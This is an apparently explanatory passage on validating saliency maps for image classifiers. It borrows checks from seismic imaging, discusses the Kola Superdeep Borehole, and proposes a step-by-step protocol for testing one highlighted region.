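EQO's poor deletion score was already a warning, but the deletion test would not be reliable on its own. In the same experiments, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score on VGG-16, 0.039, and the worst insertion score, 0.098. Deleting its scattered highlights probably covers the photograph with black specks, which could lower the deletion score wherever they fall.

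The experiment shows that a method can exploit the insertion score, but not that established methods do. Grad-CAM and RISE do not optimize the score, and their $\rho$ is low. The ratio also has limits. On a vision transformer, a version that hides patches instead of channels gave 0.453 for EQO and 0.467 for AttnLRP, an established method, so it could not identify the rerouting. Switching off channels can also put the network into internal states that no photograph produces, which is the same problem as unnatural inputs but inside the network.

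### Agreement before stacking

A seismic image gather shows partial images of the ground beneath one surface position side by side, usually ordered by the distance between source and receiver. If the velocity model is right, a real reflector has the same depth in every partial image and appears as a flat line. If a reflector lies 1,000 m down in rock with a wave speed of 2,000 m/s, migration at 2,200 m/s puts it at 1,100 m for a receiver next to the source and at 1,124 m for one a kilometre away, so the line curves downwards.

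Flatness can also reveal multiples, but only if wave speed changes with depth. In rock with a constant wave speed, a wave that bounces twice off a layer at 500 m reaches every receiver at the same time as a single reflection from 1,000 m, so the false reflector is flat. If deeper rock is faster, migration uses too high a speed for the multiple and the false reflector curves.

A gather can look wrong even when the velocity model is correct, because kinematic artifacts cross the flat reflectors as sloping lines. Stolk and Symes note that these artifacts are sometimes stronger than the real events. Sorting the data by the angle between the incoming and outgoing waves does not remove them, contrary to an earlier claim. A processor who adjusts the velocities until the sloping lines are flat makes a correct model worse.

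Saliency maps can be compared in a similar way. Agreement across noisy copies of the image rules out random speckle, agreement across baselines rules out highlights that depend on one reference image, and agreement across separately trained networks rules out accidents of the starting weights. However, the grid caused by strides appears in all three comparisons, because networks of the same design have the same strides.

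The seismic check works because false events move while real ones stay in place. In attribution, the user has to create this difference by moving the artifact relative to the object, for example with the one-pixel shifts that average out the grid.

Real features can also fail these comparisons. Two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different parts of the image, in which case their maps should differ. Saliency methods can also disagree. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT highlighted different groups of inputs, although altering the input each method ranked highest changed the network's decision almost equally often.

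Testing a highlighted region on the same noisy data used to choose it biases the result, just as choosing shifts to match a pilot does. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) corrects for this bias when computing the significance of highlighted nodes, assuming normally distributed noise. Without such a correction, a user can choose the region on one set of noisy copies and test it on another.

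### The Kola borehole

The best-known well where drilling did not reach an expected boundary is the Kola Superdeep Borehole in northwest Russia, which is more than 12 km deep. According to the Geophysical Institute's *The World's Deepest Hole*, the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1926 that a jump in seismic velocity within the crust marked a change from granite to basalt. Geologists expected to reach this change at about 7 km at Kola, but they found no basalt.

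Wikipedia's *Kola Superdeep Borehole* places the velocity change at the bottom of a layer of thoroughly fractured, water-filled metamorphic rock that extends from about 5 to 10 km deep. Cracks slow seismic waves, so the waves should speed up where the cracks end. Science Frontiers, a brief second-hand summary, reports no boundary at the expected depth. The fractured-rock account is more specific and agrees better with Scientific American's *The World's Deepest Well*, which reported in 1984 that the well had revealed the cause of the change.

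On that account, geologists were right that the seismic velocity changed at Kola but wrong about why. They had inferred the expected boundary from wave speeds, not from a layer in a migrated image, so it was not a false reflector. Shortcuts and suppressor variables can lead people to make the same kind of mistake when they interpret a saliency map.

*Project Images Crust, Collects Seismic Data in World's Largest Borehole* (Smythe, Smithson and colleagues, 1994) describes a general conflict between the steep dip of metamorphic rocks near the surface and the flat reflectors in seismic images a few kilometres down. Recordings inside the Kola well linked reflections to five zones of sheared rock and three changes of rock type. Such reflectors are real, but many are not the layers a geologist might expect.

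No test of a saliency map is as direct as drilling a well to check a seismic reflector. The closest is to intervene on the input or on the network's internal units, but an intervention that doesn't change the output is weaker evidence than a dry well. For example, if a score is the larger of two responses and both are 1, removing either one leaves the score at 1, and only removing both lowers it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem in large networks, where one pathway can make up for the loss of another.

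### A proposed protocol

The protocol proposed below borrows from the seismic checks, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. It tests one highlighted region, such as the book in the greyhound photograph, instead of ranking attribution methods. Before starting, the user fixes the region, the attribution method and its settings, and the measure, such as the share of the map's brightness that falls on the book. Changing any of these after seeing the results would bring back the pilot-trace problem.

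| Attribution step | Seismic check it borrows | Result that counts against the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the map for 19 copies of the network with entirely random weights | Migrating noise | The trained network's share is not the largest of the 20 |
| Shift the photograph by a few pixels, recompute the map and shift it back | Flatness across a gather | The highlight does not line up with the book |
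| Repeat with new noise and, if the method uses a baseline, with at least three baselines | Repeating the processing with other settings | The highlight disappears under most settings |
| Replace the book with several realistic fillings, and do the same to 20 dark regions of equal size | Deleting a reflector and simulating the data | The score changes no more than it does for the dark regions |
| Switch off the channels that supported the original prediction and replace the book again | Simulating waves that take other paths | The score changes almost as much as before |

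If training had no effect on the highlight, the trained network would have the largest share only one time in 20. The random copies need no training, so this step takes little compute. The test is least informative when the photograph contains a single object, because random networks may highlight the object too. A failure in that case means only that training didn't produce the highlight, and replacing the object is the better test.

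If replacing the book doesn't change the score, the user should replace it together with the other highlighted regions before rejecting it, because each region may contain enough evidence by itself to maintain the score. If the score changes but the effect survives without the original channels, the filling may have caused the change, and the user should try a different filling.

A suppressor variable or a shortcut can pass every step, because the network actually uses it. To find out why the network uses the book, the user needs more data, such as photographs of greyhounds without books and books without greyhounds.
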